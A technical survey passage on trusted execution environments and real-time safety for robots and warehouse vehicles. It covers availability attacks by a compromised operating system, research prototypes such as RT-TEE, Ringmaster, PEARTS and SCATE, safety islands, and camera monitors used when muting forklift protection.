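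Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of an application, called an enclave, from the operating system. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) explains that the enclave still depends on the operating system for scheduling, memory paging and interrupts, and that Intel left denial of service out of the attacks SGX is meant to resist. Intel (2018) warns in its developer guide that an attacker can discard an enclave's request to write a file and report that the write succeeded. An attacker could do the same with a brake command that an enclave sends through Linux. Intel has dropped SGX from its Core processors and now offers it on Xeon server chips, so few small robots could use it.

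Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, called Realms. Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm chips, contrasts them with TrustZone's secure world, a single fixed area that usually belongs to the platform vendor. With CCA, a robot maker could run its own protected virtual machine without asking the chipmaker to add code to the secure world.

The hypervisor creates a Realm, gives it memory and decides when it runs, but cannot read or change its contents. A separate, trusted program called the Realm Management Monitor checks the hypervisor's requests and carries out the valid ones. By default, devices cannot access a Realm's memory. A newer extension lets a Realm check a device's identity and software before accepting it, which could allow a neural network to use an accelerator without exposing its weights to Linux.

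A Realm receives hardware interrupts only through the hypervisor. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2025), a guide to CCA, a compromised hypervisor might prevent the Realm from running at all. An attacker who controls Linux has that power if Linux acts as the hypervisor, but has to break into the hypervisor first if Linux is only a guest.

| Technology | What decides when protected code runs | What an attacker who controls Linux can still do |
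|---|---|---|
| TrustZone on large processors | Usually Linux | Stop calling the trusted operating system, send it false requests, and operate any device in the normal world |
| TrustZone on microcontrollers | Calls from the RTOS, or secure interrupts | Send false messages from the main processor, and control the motor after also taking over the RTOS |
| HSM with its own processor | Its own firmware | Withhold requests, or have it sign and decrypt data for the attacker |
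| Intel SGX | Linux | Pause or end the enclave, and discard its output |
| Arm CCA | The hypervisor | Pause or destroy the Realm if Linux is the hypervisor |

### How Linux can starve protected code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) usually guarantees confidentiality, meaning that only authorised programs can read data, and integrity, meaning that only authorised programs can change it. It does not usually guarantee availability, which here means that a task gets the processor time and devices it needs before its deadline, even under attack.

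Suppose the maker of the warehouse vehicle moves the stop controller into TrustZone's secure world and leaves scheduling to Linux, as is typical. A Linux process then switches the core to the trusted operating system at regular intervals. An attacker who controls Linux can stop that process. The stop controller's code is unchanged and its keys are still secret, but it no longer runs, and the vehicle keeps moving at 2 m/s.

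*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026), a paper on TEEs for time-sensitive programs, describes a less obvious attack, in which a hostile operating system slows protected code that depends on it. The operating system can take longer to supply a page of memory or delay the result of a file read. The program still produces correct results, but some arrive after the deadline.

Arm acknowledges that the typical design provides "confidentiality but not availability". It says this is often acceptable because most trusted services exist to serve the normal world, so an attacker who blocks them only deprives the normal world of them. In Arm's example, the user can't play a copy-protected video. That reasoning does not apply to a stop controller, because people near the vehicle depend on it whether or not Linux is working.

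Arm's 2025 guide says that a trusted operating system can guarantee availability as well as confidentiality and integrity, while Realms get only the last two. This is compatible with the earlier guide, because TrustZone's hardware allows more than the typical software uses. A designer can give secure interrupts priority over all normal-world interrupts, so that a secure timer preempts Linux. The trusted operating system then needs its own real-time scheduler, and the stop controller needs sensors and motor electronics that Linux can't access. *CMSIS-Core (Cortex-M)*, the documentation of Arm's software interface for microcontrollers, describes a similar priority setting for small processors.

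Some machines can be safe without this guarantee. If the motor electronics brake whenever they stop receiving fresh, signed permission to drive, an attacker who starves the stop controller of processor time only stops the vehicle. The attacker could still immobilise every vehicle in the warehouse, and the method does not suit a drone, which cannot simply stop in the air.

### What products use TEEs for today

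Habeeb and Chen looked for TEEs that protect availability in real machines and had trouble finding examples. Deployed systems appeared to use TEEs largely for secure boot and cryptography, although researchers have proposed many designs for real-time use. Habeeb and Chen suggest two main reasons. The TEEs that are easiest to program depend on the untrusted operating system for scheduling and memory, while those that protect availability offer few services, so developers must write much more code themselves. Habeeb and Chen did not count products, and their paper proposes a solution to the problem it describes.

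Hayton's slides list a broader range of uses in cars. TEEs are common on the larger processors. Android requires them, and makers also use them with Linux and QNX. They store keys, protect video playback and secure communications, and some customers want them to hold larger amounts of data, such as driver profiles. Small microcontrollers typically have no trusted operating system, and a hardware key store is much more common. Arm's *architecting more secure world with isolation and virtualization* describes a similar progression from trusted boot and platform secrets to payments and media protection.

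The description "mainly secure boot and cryptography" is therefore too narrow for cars, but the observation about availability still holds. Hayton writes that the existing isolation between trusted applications "does not provide failure/resource isolation needed by safety critical applications". Hayton chairs GlobalPlatform's automotive task force and works for Trustonic, which sells TEEs, so this admission goes against Hayton's commercial interest. The slides suggest running several trusted operating systems under a hypervisor in the secure world as a possible future design.

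*Built-In Security for AI-Powered Automotive Futures* is Arm's marketing for Zena, its package of processor designs for car chips. It lists secure boot, protection against old firmware, key management, attestation and isolation for AI computing, but does not claim that protected code will run on time. Arm says a separate safety island handles fault monitoring.

A French research project came closer to addressing availability. In 2021, the technology research institute IRT SystemX reported on trials of ProvenCore, a trusted operating system, on six hardware platforms for vehicles. The report lists as a possible service a recovery system that would keep a control unit accessible and provide a fail-safe mode if the normal-world systems stopped responding. It gives no response times. The project put ProvenCore in the communication unit, charging controller, central gateway and infotainment system,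 but not in the units that control the brakes or steering.

Hayton and Arm describe cars, so there is less evidence for robots and factory controllers. Habeeb and Chen discuss drones, surgical robots and other computer-controlled machines but do not give separate findings for each.

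## Meeting deadlines inside a trusted execution environment

Researchers have moved scheduling into the secure world so that an attacker who controls Linux cannot starve protected code of processor time. A timer interrupt that Linux cannot mask returns the processor to the secure world at regular intervals, and a scheduler there treats Linux as one task with limited processor time. The secure world also operates the few devices that critical tasks need. The designs described here are all research prototypes.

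### RT-TEE's secure timer and two layers of scheduling

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed the approach for TrustZone in *RT-TEE*. A shorter paper, *Demo* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), lists the hardware the design needs. The secure world must control access to every device, so that no request from Linux bypasses its checks. It also needs a timer that can interrupt Linux at any point and a clock that Linux cannot change.

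In the warehouse vehicle, the timer would work like this:

1. Before Linux runs, the secure world sets its own timer.
2. When the timer expires, the processor core enters the secure world, whatever Linux is doing.
3. A top-level scheduler decides whether the secure world or Linux runs next.
4. If it chooses the secure world, a second scheduler there picks a task, such as the stop controller. If it chooses Linux, Linux's own scheduler picks the program.

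Only the top-level scheduler and the secure scheduler belong to the trusted computing base. Linux's much larger scheduler cannot take time from the secure tasks, even if it behaves incorrectly.

The secure world can miss a deadline even when it has a time budget. Suppose the top-level scheduler gives it 2 ms in every 10 ms. If it runs at the very start of one period and the very end of the next, the stop controller waits 16 ms in between. The designer has to include such gaps in the response-time calculation, choose a shorter period, or let the stop controller interrupt Linux as soon as it is ready.

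Ordinary trusted operating systems do not schedule Linux this way. OP-TEE is the best-known open-source one for TrustZone, and its documentation says that an interrupt meant for the normal world may need to be passed there even when it arrives while secure code is running. *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, describes a research project that also added a real-time scheduler to OP-TEE.

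### Protecting devices and the processor's speed

The stop controller also needs access to its sensors and motor. RT-TEE checks which device addresses and settings each request would use, and it limits how long an untrusted task can occupy a device. Without that limit, Linux could start a long transfer just before the stop controller needed the same connection.

RT-TEE records the messages that a driver sends to a device and replays them when a secure task makes the same request. This avoids moving complete drivers into the secure world, which would add a lot of trusted code. Replay works because real-time programs use their devices in predictable ways, but a task can only use previously recorded operations.

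Wang and colleagues demonstrated an attack that slows the processor without altering the scheduler. The attacker, who controls Linux, halves the clock frequency. A calculation that took 4 ms may then take about 8 ms and exceed a time budget that was previously sufficient. In a drone simulation using recorded flight data and standard OP-TEE, the drone strayed more than 3 m from its course, far enough to hit machinery. RT-TEE rejected the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the position error stayed small.

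The demonstration covers only this attack. In the original project, the team also built prototypes for large Arm processors and for microcontrollers, simulated a rover and a plane, and tested both a simulated and a real quadcopter. Wang and colleagues published code that extends OP-TEE and runs in the QEMU emulator. Developers can use it to study the design, but they would have to measure the timing on a real chip.

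### Ringmaster's shared queues

A stop controller may also have to write a log or send the vehicle's position to a server. Trusted operating systems usually lack a file system and a network stack because these would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. The controller could request these services from Linux, but with an ordinary system call it would have to wait for a response, which an attacker could delay indefinitely.

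Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster removes the wait. It uses io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program put requests in one shared queue and collect the results from another. Writing a log entry takes four steps:

1. An ordinary Linux process, called the proxy, creates the two queues. Linux passes their addresses to Ringmaster's trusted operating system, which makes the queues accessible to the protected program.
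2. The protected program copies the log entry into shared memory and adds a write request to the first queue.
3. A thread in the Linux kernel finds the request and writes the entry to the file.
4. Linux puts the result in the second queue, where the protected program finds it the next time it looks.

The protected program keeps running between steps 2 and 4. On battery-powered machines, the Linux thread that watches the queue sleeps when idle. Ringmaster can wake it with an interrupt, but Linux receives that interrupt only after the protected program has finished its work or used up its budget.

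Ringmaster's scheduler represents each Linux core as a thread with its own budget and period. Protected programs have budgets too, so none of them can take all the processor time. To stop an attacker from exhausting the system by starting many protected programs, Ringmaster makes each program that starts another give up part of its own processor time and memory.

### When Linux never answers

If Linux stops responding, the vehicle loses its log entry, but the stop controller keeps running. Ringmaster operates the critical devices itself, typically through simple connections such as a serial port or CAN, the network that links control units in cars. The protected program can still access the shared memory even if Linux crashes.

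An attacker could also fill the result queue with false entries. Ringmaster's library ignores any result that does not match a request, and its functions contain no unbounded loops. However, some requests, such as waiting for network connections, can produce many results, so the developer has to limit how many the program handles in each period.

Under Habeeb and Chen's definition of timeliness, a protected program must send a valid message to a device within a time T, and it needs at most half of T to check and send one. If Linux supplies a valid message in the first half of T, the program must send that message on time. Otherwise, it can send a backup message. If T is 10 ms, the stop controller could wait up to 5 ms for a detection and then brake if none had arrived.

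Ringmaster can run many Linux programs without changes, but they still wait for an answer to each call, as they would under Linux, so an attacker can block them by withholding answers. To prevent this, a developer has to add time limits to the calls.

### A drone that kept flying after Linux crashed

Habeeb and Chen tested Ringmaster on a quadcopter with two computers. An autopilot kept the drone stable, and a Raspberry Pi 4 planned its route and sent instructions to the autopilot over a serial link. They confirmed that, without protection, any program on the Pi could crash the drone by sending commands over that link.

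The researchers then put an obstacle on the drone's route, where its laser scanner could not see it at first. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux process, killing it after take-off made the drone fail the test. With Ringmaster, the planner ran in a protected program, and Ringmaster controlled the scanner and the serial link. The drone then avoided the obstacle even when the researchers killed the proxy, used up the system's resources or crashed Linux.

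This is good evidence that the planner no longer depended on Linux. But the separate autopilot handled stabilisation, which has much tighter deadlines than route planning. The flights therefore did not test whether Ringmaster could run such a fast control loop.

The researchers measured performance on the same type of board:

| Operation | Ordinary Linux process | Ringmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file, many requests at once | 947 MiB/s | 937 MiB/s |
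| Writing a file, many requests at once | 826 MiB/s | 804 MiB/s |
| Network server | 111 MiB/s | 111 MiB/s |
| Single small read, average | 1.63 µs | 3.02 µs |
| Single small read, slowest | 84 µs | 585 µs |

The paper's headline figure of nearly 1 GiB/s of input refers to buffered file reads. Network input reached the limit of the board's Ethernet port, about a ninth of that. Throughput overhead was only 0 to 3% because many requests were in progress at once. Single calls took on average 1.2 to 3.5 times as long as under Linux. The researchers reserved one core for the protected program in these tests, so the results do not show what happens when it shares a core with Linux.

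### Attacks that Ringmaster leaves to others

Habeeb and Chen exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, competition for caches and memory bandwidth, and side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing.

The last exclusion is the most serious for deadlines because an attacker who controls Linux could try the shared-cache attack described earlier. The scheduler would still start the stop controller on time, but the controller could use up its budget before it finished. A designer would have to combine Ringmaster with limits on cache use and memory traffic.

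Ringmaster also leaves each program to handle missing or false data. With encryption, a program can detect that Linux has changed a message from the server, but it still has to decide what to do without the message. Data from a sensor that Linux controls is harder to check because an attacker can falsify it before it is encrypted.

The trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux. Habeeb and Chen tested this code but assume it is correct. The Raspberry Pi 4 lacks the TrustZone controller that divides main memory between the two worlds, so the prototype uses a second set of page tables. A product built this way would also need an SMMU.

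### Secure code that stops the RTOS clock

On small microcontrollers, the TEE itself can cause missed deadlines, because security services that block interrupts make the RTOS lose track of time. Joia Neto and colleagues saw this both with long services, such as attestation and updates, and with short security checks that run whenever a program branches or accesses memory. Each check took little time, but the checks were so frequent that the clock error grew steadily for as long as the device ran.

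Correcting the clock alone would not be enough, because each tick can also wake a sleeping task, end a wait or give another task its turn. If the clock jumped forward by 50 ticks, the RTOS could fail to wake a task that was due to wake at tick 20.

A solution published in 2026 temporarily sends the RTOS's tick interrupts to a small handler in the secure world. The non-secure world still cannot interrupt the security service, but the handler counts every tick. When the service finishes, the secure world goes through the RTOS's lists once, wakes every task that is due and updates the timers. It also checks that the pointers in these lists lead to non-secure memory, because an attacker who controls the RTOS could otherwise make the secure world change secure data.

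The method needs no changes to the RTOS. For FreeRTOS, it adds 118 lines of secure code and takes an average of 120 processor cycles to handle a tick. For Zephyr, it adds 280 lines and takes an average of 172 cycles. But the secure code must contain the memory addresses of the RTOS's data, so a maker would need to update them whenever a new RTOS version moved that data.

Small timing errors disrupted motor control in two experiments. In the first, a security service ran every 10 ms and made FreeRTOS lose one 0.1 ms tick each time, so the clock ran 1% slow and the control program woke later and later. The average error in the motor's speed rose from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second, with a target of around 100. In the second, one 19 ms interruption made a controller with a 20 ms period miss a run, and the motor's position was off by up to 3.2 degrees. With the correction, both controllers behaved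 exactly as they did without a security service.

The correction worked so well because each interruption fitted between two runs of the controller. It cannot recover runs that a controller misses during a longer service such as attestation. Joia Neto and colleagues treat scheduling as a separate problem.

### Proving that a program ran without blocking interrupts

A proof of execution extends attestation by also showing another computer that a particular program ran from start to finish and produced a particular result, such as a distance reading. Secure code signs the result along with the hash and random number used in attestation. Earlier methods did not allow interrupts during the run, because another program could use one to tamper with the data.

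*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a design that allows interrupts but makes tampering detectable. Whenever another task interrupts the protected program, PEARTS moves the program's memory and devices into the secure world. FreeRTOS cannot schedule a program there, so a small "shadow task" takes the program's place in FreeRTOS's task list. When FreeRTOS runs the shadow task, PEARTS resumes the program.

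PEARTS also logs the time of every switch and every attempt by other software to access the program's memory or devices. It signs the log together with the result. The warehouse server could then reject a distance reading if the program had been interrupted for too long or another task had changed the sensor's settings.

A compromised RTOS can still delay the program or prevent it from running. PEARTS lets the server detect this afterwards but does not guarantee that the program meets its deadline, so it is better suited to checking the vehicle's records than to triggering its brakes.

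The researchers ran PEARTS with unmodified FreeRTOS on a 110 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller. In the simplest test, with a single task and 1,000 ticks per second, eight programs took 10.6 to 19.8% longer than without PEARTS. The overhead grew when more tasks shared the processor. A designer has to include this overhead in the response-time equation, where a 4 ms task could take almost 4.8 ms.

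### Stopping only the task that an attacker has taken over

Many of the smallest microcontrollers have no memory protection, so an attacker who takes over one task can threaten the rest. One defence, control-flow integrity, checks that each jump or return in a program goes to a permitted place. When a check fails, restarting the device also stops the healthy tasks, but only recording the violation lets the attacker continue.

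*Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan, 2025, revised 2026) proposes PAIR, a small circuit beside the processor that keeps a list of the tasks allowed to run. When a separate integrity monitor reports a violation, PAIR removes the current task from the list and triggers an interrupt that software cannot block. The RTOS then ends that task and switches to another, so only the affected task stops. If any software tries to run the task again before a trusted update, PAIR triggers another interrupt.

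The researchers used a model checker, a program that examines all possible states of a design, to verify that PAIR's circuits follow these rules. The proof does not cover the integrity monitor. PAIR does nothing if the monitor misses an attack, and it stops a healthy task if the monitor raises a false alarm.

Caulfield and colleagues report a 2.3% increase in memory and hardware. The memory figure is the worst case among 13 test programs and includes the integrity monitor. PAIR alone added less than 0.1%. PAIR does not slow tasks down during normal operation. Ending a task and switching to another took about 0.136 ms on the prototype, a reprogrammable chip.

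Ending a task also frees processor time. In the earlier example with three tasks, the third needed up to 8 ms because it had to wait for the other two. Suppose PAIR ends task 2 after it has run for 0.5 ms of its usual 2 ms. The equation for task 3 becomes

R = 4 + 0.5 + 0.136 + ⌈R/5⌉ × 1

which gives about 6.6 ms. If PAIR detects the violation only when task 2 has used its full 2 ms, the result is about 8.1 ms, slightly more than before. The remaining tasks therefore usually finish earlier, and at worst PAIR delays them by about the time it needs to switch tasks.

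The researchers simulated a syringe pump with separate tasks for the motor, temperature sensor, network and display. They attacked the network task 10.7 ms into the run. PAIR ended that task, and the pump still delivered the full dose, finishing after 23.5 ms instead of 24.6 ms.

PAIR assumes that tasks can work without each other. If it ends a task that holds a lock, other tasks may wait for that lock forever. It also treats every task alike, so if an attacker took over the stop controller, PAIR would end it and leave the motor electronics to stop the vehicle.

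### Fitting a neural network into secure memory

Running a neural network inside a TEE can keep its weights secret and stop an attacker from changing them, but most networks are too large to fit. The image classifier VGG-16, for example, needs 528 MB of memory while running, and OP-TEE allowed trusted applications 8 MB (Babar and Hasan, 2022, *Real-Time Scheduling of TrustZone-enabled DNN Workloads*). When Babar and Hasan tried to run a ten-layer network inside OP-TEE in one piece, it ran out of memory.

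The same network ran when the system loaded one layer at a time. A layer needs only its own weights and the output of the layer before it, so the largest layer determines how much secure memory the network requires. For each layer, the system copies the encrypted weights from ordinary storage into shared memory, and the secure world decrypts them and computes the layer's output.

If even one layer is too large, developers can compress the network. *DeepTrustRT* (Babar and Hasan, 2024) uses a method that removes unimportant connections and makes many of the remaining ones share a weight. According to figures cited in the paper, this reduces the storage VGG-16 needs from 552 to 11.3 MB without much loss of accuracy. A maker would still have to retest the compressed detector, because it could make new errors in rare cases, such as a person in a dark coat, even if its average accuracy were unchanged.

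### The cost of entering the secure world

Loading layers separately means entering the secure world many times. With OP-TEE, a program makes five calls to open a session, run a command and close the session. In most of their simulations, Babar and Hasan set the overhead of each visit at 20 ms. At that rate, switching alone would take 200 ms for a ten-layer detector, four times the warehouse vehicle's limit of 50 ms per image.

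They reduce the number of visits by sending several layers at once, including layers from different networks. For example, suppose there are three networks with five layers each, and secure memory can hold 7 units of data. Each layer needs 2 units in the first two networks and 1 unit in the third.

| Method | Visits to the secure world | Overhead at 20 ms per visit |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 15 | 300 ms |
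| Several layers of the same network | 5 | 100 ms |
| Layers of different networks together | 4 | 80 ms |

In the last method, three layers of the first network use 6 units, and one layer of the third fills the remaining space. This helps only when several networks have work waiting at the same time. The general idea is older. In *Optimized Trusted Execution for Hard Real-Time Applications on COTS Processors*, Mukherjee, Mishra and colleagues proposed combining trusted sections of several programs to share the overhead of switching.

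### How many deadlines the networks meet

Babar and Hasan's 2022 method scheduled up to 21.33% more task sets than a standard fixed-priority scheduler when the processor was more than 80% busy. In DeepTrustRT, combining layers instead of loading them one at a time allowed up to three times as many task sets to meet their deadlines and reduced switches by a factor of 2 to 11. Layer-by-layer loading produced no workable schedule once the tasks used about 60% of the processor.

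The task sets were randomly generated, so the results compare how easily each method schedules tasks but don't measure how often a real robot would miss a deadline. With 15 tasks and a heavily loaded processor, running the networks without a TEE still worked clearly better than either method.

The researchers also ran two object-detection networks alongside the 18 control tasks of ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, on a Raspberry Pi 3. Two tasks missed their deadlines with layer-by-layer loading, but all 20 met them with combined layers.

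However, the measured delays are far too long for fast perception. On the same type of board, moving data in and out of the secure world added between 1.3 and 7 seconds to the response time, depending on the network and the method. At 2 m/s, even the shortest delay would add 2.6 m to the warehouse vehicle's stopping distance. The benefit of combining layers is unclear, because the overhead with combined layers was lower as a share of the task's period for all three networks but higher in seconds for two of them.

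DeepTrustRT is meant to protect the network from theft, and its threat model does not include an attacker who withholds processor time or data. Protecting the detector this way could also make a stop controller in the same secure world miss its deadline. Babar and Hasan assume, as in OP-TEE, that one task cannot interrupt another inside the TEE. If a group of layers took 15 ms, the stop controller would have to wait and miss its 10 ms slot. A scheduler like Ringmaster's can interrupt a protected program, but the researchers have not combined the two designs.

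### Where to run the detector

Babar and Hasan ran their networks on the main processor. A faster detector would need a GPU or another accelerator, and the secure world would then need that device's driver and have to either control the device or share it safely with Linux. Ringmaster keeps its trusted code small by including drivers only for simple devices such as serial ports, and adding a GPU driver would lose much of that reduction in size.

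Habeeb and Chen suggest dividing the work differently on their drone. A vision program could run under Linux and send only general goals, such as a destination, while the protected program controls the flight. An attacker who took over the vision program might send the drone to the wrong place but could not send commands directly to the autopilot.

In the warehouse vehicle, the detector would likewise stay under Linux and use the GPU, and the stop controller would run in the secure world with its own distance sensor. Linux could then no longer prevent the vehicle from braking. An attacker could still steal the network's weights. They could also falsify its detections, so the stop controller would have to check for obstacles itself before accepting a report that the aisle was empty.

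## Monitors, safety islands and fallback controllers

The stop controller has its own processor time, memory and distance sensor, but it also needs a rule for when to override the neural network. Many systems take that rule from a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller that doesn't need to be verified runs the machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring it to safety. The simple controller takes over just before it would lose that ability.

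### When the simple controller takes over

The states from which the simple controller can still succeed form the recovery region. For the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built, the region contained the states with an instability index below 1. For the warehouse vehicle, the simple controller applies full braking, and the state consists of the speed v and the gap g to the nearest obstacle. The network may keep driving while

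g > v²/(2a) + v × t

The right side is the stopping distance introduced earlier, where a is the braking deceleration and t is the reaction time from the distance measurement until the brakes engage. Suppose a new laser scan arrives every 50 ms, the stop controller runs every 10 ms and the brakes need 40 ms to engage, so t is 0.1 s. At 2 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle again needs 1.2 m to stop.

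This condition assumes a constant speed until the brakes engage, but the network is still in command during that time and might accelerate. The pendulum's monitor had a similar weakness. If the motor can accelerate the vehicle at 1 m/s², the vehicle covers 0.205 m in the 0.1 s and reaches 2.1 m/s. It then needs another 2.1²/4 = 1.10 m to stop. Other assumptions matter far more. Each row of this table adds one to the row above:

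| Worst case the designer allows for | Gap at which braking must start |
|---|---|
| The vehicle holds 2 m/s until the brakes engage | 1.20 m |
| The network accelerates until the brakes engage | 1.31 m |
| A person walks towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s | 3.15 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking deceleration | 5.93 m |

With the last figure, the vehicle would brake whenever anyone came within 6 m, making it useless in a busy aisle. At 1 m/s, the same assumptions give a threshold of only 2.63 m. A designer can therefore lower the speed limit in steps as obstacles get closer, as in the rover experiment, and keep full braking for the last step.

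Simplex is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the network outputs random numbers. The guarantee still depends on the measured gap, the brakes and the stop controller's timing. If the floor is more slippery than the designer assumed, the vehicle may hit someone even though the stop controller's code is correct.

### Checking commands before they reach the motor

A monitor can also check each command before it reaches the motor and block dangerous ones, but every check takes time. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, ran such checks in TrustZone's secure world on a Raspberry Pi 3. The designer lists the valid commands for each state. For example, a line-following rover that has drifted left may only steer right, and its wheel speeds must stay within fixed limits.

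The rover's control task issues four commands every 200 ms. Switching into OP-TEE took about 66 ms each time, so checking all four commands took 261 ms and the task missed its deadline. On a simulated microcontroller running FreeRTOS, a switch took only 2 ms.

The SCATE system checks as many commands as the deadline allows and chooses them at random, because an attacker could easily avoid a fixed selection. It calculates the probabilities by treating the choice as a game between a designer, who selects commands to check, and an attacker, who selects commands to falsify. In one example, a task issues three commands and has time to check two. SCATE checks commands 1 and 2 in 25% of cycles, 2 and 3 in 25%, and 1 and 3 in 50%. A false version of command 2 therefore gets through half the time, and a false version of command 1 or 3 a quarter of the time.

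Hasan and Mohan tested four machines, with 1,000 simulated attacks on each, and measured how long SCATE took to detect an attack compared with checking everything:

| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Cycle | Average delay | Delay in the slowest 1% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 200 ms | 1 cycle | at least 3 cycles (0.6 s) |
| Flight controller | 2 of 5 | 200 ms | 2 cycles | at least 8 cycles (1.6 s) |
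| Robotic arm | 2 of 4 | 250 ms | 3 cycles | at least 12 cycles (3 s) |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 300 ms | 2 cycles | at least 8 cycles (2.4 s) |

All four machines met their deadlines with SCATE, but none did when every command was checked. SCATE used 30 to 47% less processor time than checking every command, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as checking none.

Selective checking lets unchecked commands go straight to the motors, so the claim in the paper's abstract that "only verified actuation commands are ever sent to the physical system" cannot be true of it. The attack on the flight controller could stop a propeller, which the researchers say would crash the aircraft instantly, yet detection took an extra 0.4 s on average. Selective checking is better suited to attacks that take many cycles to cause harm.

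The simulated attacks also all broke rules that the checker already contained, so the experiment measured how quickly SCATE finds known violations, not how often its rules would miss an attack. Since switching takes up most of the time, a designer could try sending all four commands to the secure world together, much as DeepTrustRT combines the layers of a neural network. The task would then have to calculate all four before issuing the first.

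### Safety islands and external microcontrollers

A safety island is a small processor that supervises the rest of its chip and has its own power, clock and connections. Its code runs all the time, so it does not wait for Linux or for a switch between worlds.

NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the safety island on the Orin chip. The island has four processors, each made of two cores in lockstep: both cores execute the same instructions, and hardware compares the results. This catches a flipped bit in one core but not a programming error. The island has 3 MB of shared memory and its own clock crystal and voltage supply. Firewalls restrict access from the rest of the chip, and two CAN controllers let the island communicate with other control units.

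In the warehouse vehicle, the island could handle a serious GPU fault like this:

1. The GPU's error-detection circuit signals a hardware safety manager inside the island.
2. The safety manager alerts the island's processors and activates an error pin that leads to a separate microcontroller outside the chip.
3. The island sends a stop command to the motor electronics over CAN.
4. If the motor does not slow down in time, the external microcontroller cuts its power and applies the brakes.

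The external microcontroller is necessary because the island is on the same chip as everything it supervises, so overheating or physical damage could disable both despite their separate supplies. According to NVIDIA, the IGX Thor robot computer has this microcontroller on the carrier board, apart from the module that holds the main chip. The two exchange error signals, and heartbeats (regular messages that show a program is still running) let each level detect when another has stopped sending them. However, a program can keep sending heartbeats while calculating wrong results.

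The island also depends on the main chip to start. On Orin, the island has no permanent storage, so the chip's bootloader has to load its software. A boot failure should therefore leave the vehicle stationary. The external microcontroller can ensure this by keeping the brakes on until it receives a valid heartbeat.

NVIDIA rates the Thor chip as compatible with SIL 2 and the island with SIL 3 for random hardware faults. James (2026), in *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI*, calls the island "certified" to the SIL 3 capability level, but NVIDIA uses the weaker words "capable" and "compatible".

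The island's inputs matter as much as its power supply. An island connected directly to a laser scanner can measure the gap itself. If it receives only the detector's results from Linux, it can check that they are recent and uncorrupted but cannot verify that the aisle is empty.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

When cameras are the only source of evidence, designers can add a monitor that checks whether the images are good enough for the network. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes one for fixed cameras. During installation, the monitor records the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour of each camera's images. It then compares live images with that record and marks the camera as invalid if the difference persists. It can detect a covered or fogged lens, lost focus, a failed light or damaged video. At startup, it treats every camera as invalid until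 it has received enough healthy images.

The monitor uses the same camera streams as the detector, so it can identify what is wrong with an image but has no other view of the scene. If a pallet hides a person, the image is still normal. A camera stuck on one clear picture of an empty aisle would also show normal brightness and sharpness. This fault would not affect a laser scanner, although steam could interfere with both sensors.

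Detectors also fail on clear images. Lerch (2026) points out that they can miss pedestrians or workers without warning, and that monitors for unfamiliar input do not directly predict these misses. For example, an image containing the person in a dark coat may look ordinary as a whole. Lerch proposes a monitor trained to predict the misses. It compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a separate, general-purpose vision model, and treats a large angle between the two as a warning. The second model may detect a person the detector missed, but it cannot detect someone outside the image.

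Two rates determine whether such a monitor is useful. The missed-detection rate is the share of the detector's failures that the monitor does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good images that it flags. The warehouse vehicle processes 20 images a second, so a 1% false-alarm rate would cause 12 alarms a minute. Requiring five flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would make alarms far less frequent, but the monitor would take about 0.25 s to react, during which the vehicle travels 0.5 m. NVIDIA's description of its monitor gives neither rate, nor how long a problem must persist.

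### Muting a forklift's own protection

NVIDIA uses this monitor in an example for loading trailers. Autonomous forklifts often crawl or stop inside a trailer because their sensors mistake its walls and cargo for obstacles. In the example, cameras in the building check whether anyone is nearby. If the area is clear, the system mutes the forklift's own protection, meaning that it temporarily switches it off. The process has four stages:

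1. A neural network detects people and forklifts. Other software reports when one of them crosses a virtual line at the trailer's entrance, or when a person is in the restricted area around it.
2. The image monitor marks cameras it does not trust, and the system discards reports from those cameras.
3. An integrator combines reports from several cameras and discards old ones. The default limit in NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* is one second.
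4. A state machine, which can run on the safety island, mutes or restores the protection.

According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, in the last stage the state machine mutes the protection only if the forklift is in the trailer, no people are counted inside and nobody is in the restricted area. If any of these conditions fails, the state machine restores the protection.

Certain faults also restore the protection, including lost heartbeats and the failure of all safety-relevant cameras. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, the protection then stays on until an outside controller requests a release. NVIDIA tells operators to check the area first, because the software checks only for its own faults before granting a release. But the program that receives the commands also requests a release automatically after a restart. If the fault has cleared by then, the system can return to normal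 without anyone having checked the area.

### What muting does to the AI's errors

In the warehouse vehicle, a missed detection is tolerable because the stop controller measures distances itself. Muting removes that second check. If the cameras then miss a person, the forklift may not stop, so the AI's error rate becomes part of the safety function's failure rate.

Suppose people enter the loading area 20 times a day while the protection is muted, and the cameras miss one entry in 1,000. That is one missed person every 50 days, or 1,200 hours. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, this is about 80 times the rate that SIL 1 allows for a continuously operating function. A second camera would help less than its error rate suggests, because the same network analyses both images and poor lighting can affect both.

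The system counts people in the trailer by adding one for each entry and subtracting one for each exit, so missing an entry is more dangerous than missing an exit. A missed exit keeps the protection on unnecessarily, while a missed entry leaves the count at zero with someone inside. Discarding old reports has a similar effect. The system should ignore an outdated "area clear" report, but it should still count a late report that someone entered, because that person crosses the line only once and no second report will follow.

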